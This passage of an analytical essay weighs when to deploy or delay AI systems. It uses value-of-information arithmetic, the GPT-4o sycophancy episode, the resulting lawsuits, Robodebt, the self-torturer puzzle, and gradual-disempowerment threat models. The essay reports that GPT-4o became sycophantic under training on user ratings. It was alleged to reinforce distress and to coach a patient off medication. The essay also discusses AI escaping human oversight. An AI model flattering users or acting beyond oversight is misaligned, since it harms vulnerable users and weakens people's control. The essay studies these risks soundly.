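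The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. If the chance of harm is 10% instead of 20%, deploying now is worth 9 − 3 = 6, and waiting is worth at most 5.4 even if it reveals every danger. People who disagree about whether to delay an AI system may therefore agree about the value of information and differ only on how likely the harm is. A 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which the OECD chapter describes, similarly found that the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

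Whether the harm is reversible also matters a great deal. If the company could withdraw a harmful system after losing only 5, deploying now would be worth 8 − 1 = 7, more than waiting with perfect information. With a 20% chance of harm, waiting can be better only if the loss is greater than 16. Even an irreversible step can be worth taking. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher, who said in their original paper that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action and that people should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

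### When only use will teach

The forest example assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone clears the forest. But some information comes only from going ahead. For example, a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for going ahead somewhat, but they think most environmental questions are different. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of rainforest plants without anyone cutting down the forest.

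A laboratory can test whether a model gives dangerous instructions without releasing it, but finding out there whether AI will replace workers is much harder. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that slowing down makes little sense for harms that people can assess only in real use. He makes an exception for rollouts that people can't undo, because learning about the harm afterwards may not help.

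A small trial can provide some of the learning at less risk. Suppose that waiting would reveal nothing, but a trial on a tenth of the users would reveal every harmful case and lose 3 instead of 30. If the company then deploys only the safe systems, for the reduced gain of 6, the plan is worth 4.8 − 0.6 = 4.2, before counting any benefit from the trial itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, similarly treats a pilot as a way for a firm to learn about its own organisation while leaving the larger decision open. However, the model covers only the firm's own returns, not harm to the public.

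In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) similarly conclude that society should adopt a technology gradually if people can learn about its risks over time. They also find that if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more productive technology brings larger benefits, but it would also do more damage if it turned out to be dangerous.

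Trials work well only for harms that grow with the number of users. If one person could use a model to make a biological weapon, restricting the model to a tenth of the users might make a disaster less likely, but it would not make the disaster a tenth of the size.

### What delay costs

People who go without a useful system lose its benefits, and the loss may be hard to see because nobody can identify the patients or customers it would have helped. Even the prospect of regulation can cause this kind of loss. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% once an extension of product liability became possible. Some of the missing implants may have been dangerous, so the 35% doesn't measure the harm done, but it suggests that companies respond to rules before they are adopted.

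Waiting can also let damage build up. The OECD chapter notes that people often want to postpone action on climate change until the science improves, to avoid spending money they can't recover. But the planet keeps warming while they wait, and the warming may be irreversible too. Whether it is cautious to delay therefore depends on what harm continues in the meantime.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more ambitious argument about the harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a simplified version, someone with 40 years left to live is offered an operation that will either kill them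 or let them live for 400 years. The operation raises their expected lifespan as long as the chance of death is below 90%, because a 10% chance of 400 years gives an expected 40 years.

The same gamble looks far worse if extinction also matters because it prevents all future generations, as it does in Ord's definition. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that Bostrom left out other important factors, including an analysis of how to minimise the risk to humanity's future. In a forum discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection doesn't rest only on future generations, because he is 58 and is worried that AI will kill him before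 he reaches 65.

Bostrom finds that, for many settings of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). This fits the calculation about waiting, since a late pause should have a higher q. Researchers can probably learn more from a month with the finished system than from a month spent guessing what it will be like.

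But a late pause is risky, as in Kokotajlo's example of the unreleased AGI. If competitors are a few weeks behind, they may release their own systems before the developer has learned anything. The pause works only if the developer's lead is longer than the time it needs to study the system and act on the results, or if the competitors have agreed to stop too. Such an agreement takes time to reach, so negotiations would have to start well before the AGI exists.

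According to Wiblin, Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium requires society to decide to restart it. Requiring that decision would make it easier to tie the end of a delay to what people have learned. It would also make it easier for the delay to continue after people have stopped learning from it, which is what Bostrom and Gans worry about.

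### A stated last date

In December 2025, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, predicted that humanity will have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as soon as 2027, whether to let AI systems train themselves (Landymore, *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom Us All*). He called letting them do so the "ultimate risk". It could lead to rapid scientific and medical progress, but Kaplan said that once people are no longer involved, they may not know what the AIs are doing and could lose control of them.

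Kaplan's dates come from his expectations about progress. He thought AI would be able to do most white-collar work within two to three years, and he conceded that progress might stop but didn't expect it to. Landymore points out that dramatic warnings from AI companies can also serve as advertising, and that experts such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, doubt that language models can lead to systems this powerful. These are reasons to be unsure about the dates, but the early end of the range does not look absurd, since in November 2026 Anthropic determined, based on the models it expects, that its early-warning threshold for automated AI research had been met.

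Kaplan was forecasting when people will have to choose whether to let AI train itself, but the last chance to prepare for that choice may come earlier. To refuse, governments would need a way to detect whether companies were letting AI train itself, and the power to stop them. If setting that up took two years, governments would have to start by the beginning of 2028 to be ready for 2030. To be ready for the beginning of 2027, they would have had to start by the beginning of 2025, almost a year before Kaplan's interview.

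It is also unclear who would make the decision. Kaplan spoke of humanity deciding, but a company can hand over more of its research to AI without asking anyone else. Larger models already help train smaller ones, a process called distillation, although people still direct it. If companies remove people from the work one task at a time, they may take the ultimate risk without anyone explicitly deciding to.

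## Why harm can appear long after release

A developer can delay a release, test the system carefully for months and still see no sign of a real danger. There are four common reasons:

1. The harm is rare, so a small test probably won't include a case of it.
2. It takes time to develop, so it appears after the test has ended.
3. It is scattered over people who don't know of one another, so each of them sees a single case.
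4. It looks like something that would have happened anyway, so nobody can tell which cases the system caused.

Each of these kinds of harm has to be detected in a different way. A larger test catches rare harm, but slow harm requires a longer test. Scattered harm becomes visible when somebody collects reports in one place. Researchers can recognise harm that resembles ordinary misfortune only by comparing users with similar people who did not use the system.

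### Rare harm

Suppose that 1 chatbot session in 10,000 harms the user, and that the developer runs 3,000 test sessions before release. Each session has a 0.9999 chance of being harmless, so the chance that all of them are is

0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74

The developer therefore has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After release, 100 million sessions would cause about 10,000 harms. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. Even with only one session each per week, they would reach 100 million sessions in about a day and a half.

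When a test finds no harm, statisticians can use the rule of three to estimate how high the rate of harm could still be. If the true rate is p per session, the chance of seeing no harm in n sessions is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a developer who sees no harm in n sessions can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Here, "95% confident" means that if the rate were any higher, a test of n sessions would find no harm less than 5% of the time.

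| Clean test sessions | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harms in 100 million sessions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The 3,000 clean sessions rule out only harm rates above 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the true rate in the example. To be confident that the rate is no more than one harm in 100 million sessions, the developer would need 300 million clean sessions, three times as many as in the release.

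Testers can do much better than this if they know which conversations to test. If harm happens in 1 of every 100 conversations with people who are already in distress, 300 realistic conversations of that kind give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. But this works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If testers hold short, cheerful conversations and the harm comes from long, unhappy ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of harm only for the kind they tested.

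### Slow harm

Now suppose that the harm takes six months to appear in half of the people it will eventually affect, and that half of the remaining cases appear in each six months after that. The share visible after t months is

1 − 2^(−t/6)

A one-month trial sees about 11% of the harm, a three-month trial 29%, and a year-long trial 75%.

Slow harm is even harder to find if it is also rare. If a system will eventually harm 1 person in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 people should contain three victims on average. Researchers who follow everyone for long enough have a 5% chance of finding none. If they stop after a month, the expected number of cases falls to 0.33, and the chance of seeing none rises to 72%.

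They could make up for the short trial by recruiting about nine times as many people, since they would see about a ninth of the cases. This works only if some of the harm appears early. If a user needs at least two months to become dependent on a chatbot, a one-month trial will find no dependent users, however many people take part.

### Scattered harm, and harm that looks ordinary

The 10,000 people harmed in 100 million sessions would probably be harder to notice if they were scattered than if they all lived in one town. Suppose they are spread at random among the patients of 50,000 doctors. About 82% of the doctors would see no case, 16% would see one, and fewer than 2% would see two or more. A doctor who sees one patient in crisis after months of talking to a chatbot has little reason to suspect a pattern. Someone has to bring the cases together, such as a regulator, a journalist, a lawyer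 or the company.

Even a complete count may not reveal the harm. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 10,000 of them (1%) would have a mental health crisis in any given year without it. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 100. If the chatbot causes 100 more crises, the total of 10,100 is still within the range that chance could explain.

Researchers would notice an extra 500 crises only if they knew how many to expect among these users. People who turn to a chatbot for company may already be lonelier than average. A developer can solve this problem by giving a new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with everyone else, as long as it measures the right outcome for long enough.

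### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran such a comparison before it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

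OpenAI traces the sycophancy to how it trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also made changes to better use memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

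Before the launch, the company's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users on the new version with users on the old one, people seemed to like the update. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off.

The testers were not looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

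The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger test would not have helped much, because the flattery was not rare. The A/B test had a comparison group, but it measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use. If the harm comes from people enjoying flattery that is bad for them, the results of such a test can improve as the harm gets worse. The test was also poorly suited to detecting slow effects. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

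Afterwards, the company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models early. It still expected its tests to miss some problems that would appear only in real use.

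OpenAI could notice and undo the flattery within days because it was visible in individual conversations. If a user slowly became dependent on the chatbot or lost touch with reality, the harm would be much harder to see, and restoring an older version would not undo it. The harm would also be hard to trace to one version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so harm that took six months to develop would probably span two or three of them.

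### What the lawsuits allege, and what courts have decided

Families and users have since sued OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm that they blame on ChatGPT. *Case Update*, from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents many of the plaintiffs, traces the coordinated Californian cases to GPT-4o. The cases are not limited to the update that OpenAI withdrew, because several of the deaths happened months after the company had restored the earlier version.

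In February 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate twelve of these cases. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) deals with how the courts should manage the cases and makes no finding on whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. In their petition for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that fostered psychological dependency, citing its memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and heightened sycophancy.

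One mother's allegations show how a short trial could miss such harm. According to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, her daughter started using ChatGPT in 2023 for help with computers and games consoles. Over the next 18 months, she began confiding in it about her relationships and suicidal thoughts. She died in July 2025. Her mother alleges that the chatbot affirmed her feelings instead of directing her to help. If this account is right, a researcher studying her first month of use might have found only questions about computers.

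Another case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a harm would have happened anyway. The parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan, which no doctor had approved, for coming off her medication. She died in February 2026. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that, according to her parents' complaint, the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. People with epilepsy can die this way without having used a chatbot, so counting such deaths would not show whether ChatGPT contributed to hers. Her parents rely instead on evidence specific to her, including the alleged plan and the low level of medication in her body after death.

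OpenAI denied the allegations made by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. After another death, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. In the epilepsy case, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had since discontinued the model, GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after the woman reportedly died and about 21 months after the model's launch.

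The coordinated proceeding had at least 18 cases by June, when Florida became the first state to sue. Eight more state attorneys general and four private plaintiffs filed suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the attorneys general did not wait for federal rules on AI.

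These are still allegations. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but he was ruling on whether it could continue alongside a related state case. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether the model caused the mother's death and whether it caused the son's suicide are not necessarily the same question. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported on 1 December that whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still unsettled.

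The lawsuits have brought scattered cases together, which no family could have done alone. But they can't show how common the harm is, because some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have died by suicide even if they had never used it, and some people who were harmed may never sue. Lawsuits also come late, and several of these became public only after someone had died.

### Robodebt

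Harm can continue for years even after many people have noticed it. In 2015, the Australian government started an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the second half. A year has 26 fortnights, so averaging their earnings over the year gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but now seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight, and the government may ask them to repay money they never owed.

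Warnings about Australia's Robodebt scheme began before the scheme itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, examined how people who helped design it had set aside concerns about its legality. The government began a pilot in April 2015. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's summary of the commission's report, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and a tribunal that reviews government decisions repeatedly ruled against income averaging. The scheme continued anyway, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes.

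By the time Robodebt ended, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of at most about A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

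The government stopped only when it was about to lose in court. Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts, challenged it in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone, and it conceded Amato's case.

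The scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people, so rarity can't explain why this took so long. Nor can a delay in the harm itself, because people could be distressed as soon as a notice arrived. The problem may have been harder to see at first because the cases were scattered. Someone who received a single notice may have suspected that their own records were wrong, especially since some people had been overpaid. But none of this explains the years after 2016, when the criticism was already public.

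### Why the signals were not triggers

In both cases, somebody noticed a problem before the launch, but no rule said what had to happen next.

| | GPT-4o update | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Signal before launch | The model "felt" slightly off | Concerns about legality |
| Who held it | Some of OpenAI's expert testers | People involved in designing the scheme |
| Signal after launch | User feedback and internal monitoring | Public criticism, tribunal rulings and inquiries |
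| Who held it | OpenAI | The public, the tribunal, oversight agencies and the government |
| Why it was not a trigger | Testers could advise against a launch, but their doubts did not block it | A ruling could cancel one person's debt without suspending the scheme |
| What ended it | OpenAI's own decision, within days | A court challenge, almost three years after the heavy criticism |

OpenAI reacted much faster, but its decision was easier. It could restore the old version in about a day, and it had good commercial reasons to fix a chatbot that was annoying its users. The Australian government had adopted Robodebt as a budget measure, so stopping it meant giving up expected revenue and perhaps repaying money already collected. The people who received the notices could not switch to another welfare agency.

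The difference in speed therefore doesn't show that companies generally respond to harm faster than governments. OpenAI acted quickly on a fault that was obvious and easy to correct, but it kept GPT-4o in the consumer app until February 2026. The courts still have to decide whether the model was causing slower, less visible harm during that time.

A rule written in advance could have required a response to either signal. The Australian government could have promised to suspend averaging after, say, ten tribunal rulings against the practice, until a court had decided whether it was legal. The rulings would then have affected everyone with a debt, and officials could have stopped without first admitting a mistake. OpenAI could have required a longer trial whenever two or more expert testers objected to a model's behaviour.

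Under such rules, testers will sometimes object to a harmless change, and a tribunal can be wrong. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' impressions is a step towards a trigger, but the company did not specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly. It will therefore still have to decide whether a few testers' unease is enough to stop a launch when the metrics are good.

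## How small acceptable steps add up to serious harm

Better tests and clear triggers can stop one harmful system, but they may not help when the harm comes from many decisions that are each reasonable on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

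### The self-torturer

The best-known example comes from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the steps are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try out all the settings. The dial then returns to where it was, and he chooses whether to leave it there or advance it by one step. He gets $10,000 for each step but can never undo one. If he reaches 1,000, he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

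The man prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Under the standard theory of rational choice, such circular preferences are irrational. Quinn thought they were perfectly natural and that the theory needed revising. He advised making a reasonable plan at the start and keeping to it unless new information comes to light.

*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) separates two questions that a solution must answer. The first is what mistake a man made if he ends up at setting 1,000 and every step was an improvement. The second is how it can be reasonable to stop at setting 300, when 301 feels the same and pays $10,000 more.

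### Whether there is a right place to stop

*Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) argues, against Quinn, that the steps are not really harmless. Suppose the man tries each setting many times and writes down how it feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and the next setting 96% and 4%. He would never notice this difference by comparing the two settings once, but it is evidence that the second hurts slightly more. Since he feels nothing at 0 and agony at 1,000, the frequencies have to change somewhere in between.

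If he would pay $12 million to escape the pain at 1,000, each of the thousand steps cost him $12,000 on average, but he received only $10,000 for it. Some steps must have left him worse off, even though he could not feel which ones.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, explain why people overlook such costs. When two options are nearly equal in one respect, people often treat them as equal and decide on the remaining differences. Suppose a manager ranks three job applicants:

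| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The manager cares most about intelligence but ignores a difference of one point. He or she therefore prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, based on experience. But Z is two points more intelligent than X, which is too much to ignore, so the manager prefers Z to X. A reviewer who calls the risk of each new AI model negligible can make the same mistake, because every comparison leaves out the small differences.

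Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), doubt that this solves the whole problem. They imagine that each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer. If a smoker enjoys every cigarette equally, each one offers the same pleasure for the same risk, so there is no point at which smoking another becomes a worse choice. The standard theory would allow the smoker only to smoke every cigarette or to smoke none. Yet someone who smokes a few and then quits to protect their health seems rational.

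Their solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular minute of writing is necessary to finish the book, but a writer who always reads one more newspaper article instead will never finish. The pattern is irrational even though no single choice in it is. In the same way, the self-torturer has to stop somewhere that leaves him with an acceptable amount of pain and money, and he can reasonably refuse a step that would look worth taking if it were the only one offered.

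In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that this argument fails even for the self-torturer. The sorites is the ancient puzzle that removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson argues that if vague projects are only another version of this puzzle, they can't justify a radical change to the theory of rational choice.

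### What this means for a fixed cutoff

The replies support choosing a stopping point in advance for different reasons. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, there is a best place to stop, and a round number is a guess at it that should be revised as measurements improve. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, there is only a range of acceptable places, and any number within it will do. But they also think that someone who planned to stop at 25 and stops at 26 has done nothing irrational, as long as 26 is acceptable too.

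The philosopher Michael Bratman disagrees because he thinks someone who abandons the plan at 25 has little reason to expect to keep to a later one. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that rational people can expect to stop in time, since they know the end is terrible. However, they concede that anyone who would go all the way if they abandoned the plan should keep to it.

Companies and governments are often closer to Bratman's case. The people who decide whether to take step 26 may not be the ones who set the limit at 25, and the argument for step 26 will work just as well for step 27. An arbitrary limit can therefore be useful to an institution even if a perfectly rational person would not need one.

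White offers a way to check a step even when nobody made a plan. The man may advance the dial only if doing so could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start. This means comparing a setting with all the earlier ones instead of the "shifting baseline" of the setting just before it. If neighbouring settings are too similar to compare, he can look at every fiftieth one. If 300 is clearly better than every earlier setting in that series, but 350 is clearly worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300.

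### Two hundred acceptable releases

Suppose a regulator allows any AI release whose chance of causing a disaster is no more than 0.5%. Developers make 200 releases, each with a chance of 0.1%, well under the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

Twenty companies that each released two models a year would reach 200 releases in five years.

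| Releases | Total risk at 0.1% each | Total risk at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |

By the sixth release, the total risk is above the limit for a single release. To keep the total for 200 releases at 5%, the regulator would have to limit each release to about 0.026%, roughly a twentieth of the original limit. It would also have to guess how many releases there will be.

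The risks may not be independent. If all 200 models share one hidden flaw, and either all of them cause a disaster or none does, the total risk is still 0.1%. The total can't be higher than 200 × 0.1% = 20%. Models built by similar methods probably share some flaws, so 18% is near the top of the range. But 18% would be an underestimate if later, more capable models were riskier than the early ones.

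Whether a total risk of 18% makes the releases a mistake also depends on their benefits. Suppose each release brings 1 unit of benefit and a disaster would do 500 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.5 per release, less than the benefit, and the expected net benefit of all 200 releases is about 200 − 91 = 109. If a disaster would do 2,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 2 per release, so not even one release is worth it. The regulator's limit would allow all 200 in both cases.

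Some people, like Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker, will accept a 0.1% chance of a disaster but refuse an 18% chance, whatever the benefits. Anyone who holds this view about AI needs a limit on the total risk across releases, because a limit on each release doesn't cap the total.

Experience is unlikely to correct the mistake in time. There is an 82% chance that all 200 releases go well, which would leave the regulator with a spotless record. The next 50 releases at the same risk would still, together, have a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

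### The moving baseline of marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond that of systems already available. Judging each model by its marginal risk can have a similar effect, but in this case the danger itself grows with each release.

Suppose a novice using the tools of 2021 had a 1% chance of making a certain weapon. A rule allows any new model that raises this chance by no more than 0.5 percentage points above the best model already available. Each new model raises it by 0.4 percentage points.

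| Release | Chance of success with the new model | Added to the previous model | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Tenth | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

Every model passes, yet the novice is now five times as likely to succeed. With a baseline fixed in 2021, the second model would have failed. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry uses that baseline, which avoids this problem. Two companies can also raise the baseline by taking turns releasing models, and each can truthfully say that its own model added very little.

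There are still good reasons to use marginal risk. A developer that withholds a model prevents only the risk the model would have added. If people can already download an equally capable one, withholding the new model denies ordinary users its benefits without stopping attackers, who can use the old one. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful with age. Once widely available models are far more helpful than the tools of 2021, even a model weaker than all of them will fail the test.

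Tenenbaum and Raffman support this side with an example. Barry has chronic back pain that he did nothing to cause. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't notice. He would be sensible to accept, even if a self-torturer with the same pain should have stopped long ago, because Barry faces only one such choice rather than a series.

A company that compares its fifth model with its own fourth is like the self-torturer, because it chose the earlier steps and could see where they were leading. The same is true of a government that approves every release in a country. A small developer entering a market full of dangerous models is more like Barry. Most large developers are in between, since they can foresee the pattern but control only part of it. Clauses in safety frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards because of what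 its competitors do raise the same difficulty.

A developer could report a model's marginal risk, to show how much good it would do to withhold it, along with the total increase in risk since a fixed date, to show whether somebody with power over the whole series of models needs to act. Benefits should be measured from the same baseline as risk, because a model that adds little danger to a crowded market may also add little benefit.

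### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe through a series of small steps. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one of his scenarios, AI makes society much better at pursuing easily measured goals than at pursuing what people really want, and people gradually lose the ability to change course.

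Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the gradual path to an existential catastrophe from AI "accumulative". On this view, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event, which may be quite modest, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. On the "decisive" view, the catastrophe comes as one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the resources it needs for some harmless-sounding goal.

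People usually classify the smaller disruptions as social or ethical problems, including manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. For example, fake news reports might destroy trust in the media while unemployment weakens support for the government. A cyberattack on the banks could then start a panic that nobody can calm, even though a healthier society would have survived the same attack. Kasirzadeh argues that researchers who separate social risks from existential ones neglect how the two are related.

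Harm accumulates in this way only if society takes damage faster than it recovers. Suppose AI causes 2 units of damage each year, and society collapses when the total reaches 30. If society repairs 10% of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20, so society never collapses. If it repairs only 5%, the total rises towards 40 and passes 30 in the 28th year. The two totals are hard to tell apart for the first few years, and after three years they are about 5.4 and 5.7.

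Unlike the self-torturer, who can never turn back the dial, societies can sometimes undo damage, so supporting the accumulative view requires evidence about repair as well as harm.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because machines become the more competitive choice for almost everything people do in these areas. This could happen without a final shock, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or AI systems that conspire to take power.

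Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company, and partly because the institutions depend on people's work. Shoppers in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the shoppers have money because they do useful work themselves. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the importance of this dependence on human work because no one has ever seen an economy without it.

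From there the process has several steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most mental work. Companies that insist on close human supervision fall behind those that hand over decisions.
2. Copying an AI system is much faster than training a person, and employers of people face wage rules and taxes that AI labour mostly avoids. Investors therefore move their money to companies that rely on AI.
3. People expect machines to take over certain jobs and stop training for them, which makes the machines more necessary.
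4. Wages become a smaller part of the economy. Strikes and boycotts lose their force, and companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.
5. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to protect people's jobs. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to care what its citizens think.
6. People can no longer command resources or affect important outcomes. In the worst case they can't afford land, energy or food, although the economy as a whole is rich.

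Closer supervision may not prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's concern that AI systems will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. They also argue that it is not enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend. A system that does so can still help a company replace its staff.

People might not notice the loss while they are getting richer. Suppose the economy grows by 5% a year and labour's share falls by one percentage point a year from 60%. After 30 years the share is 30%, but the economy is 4.3 times as large, so total wages have more than doubled. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage relative disempowerment. Government payments or income from stocks could keep people comfortable for a long time, but people who live on this income can't threaten to stop working.

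Testing one AI model before release would not reveal any of this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path from capable AI to widespread use, job losses, and people unable to meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen later in that path, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

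### Objections to the gradual scenarios

New technology has usually made people better off. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, while machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines did narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work, but AI may be able to do that work too. If they are right, the stable share is poor evidence about the future. But their theory is also hard to test now, because its most important step, AI taking over complex work, has not happened yet.

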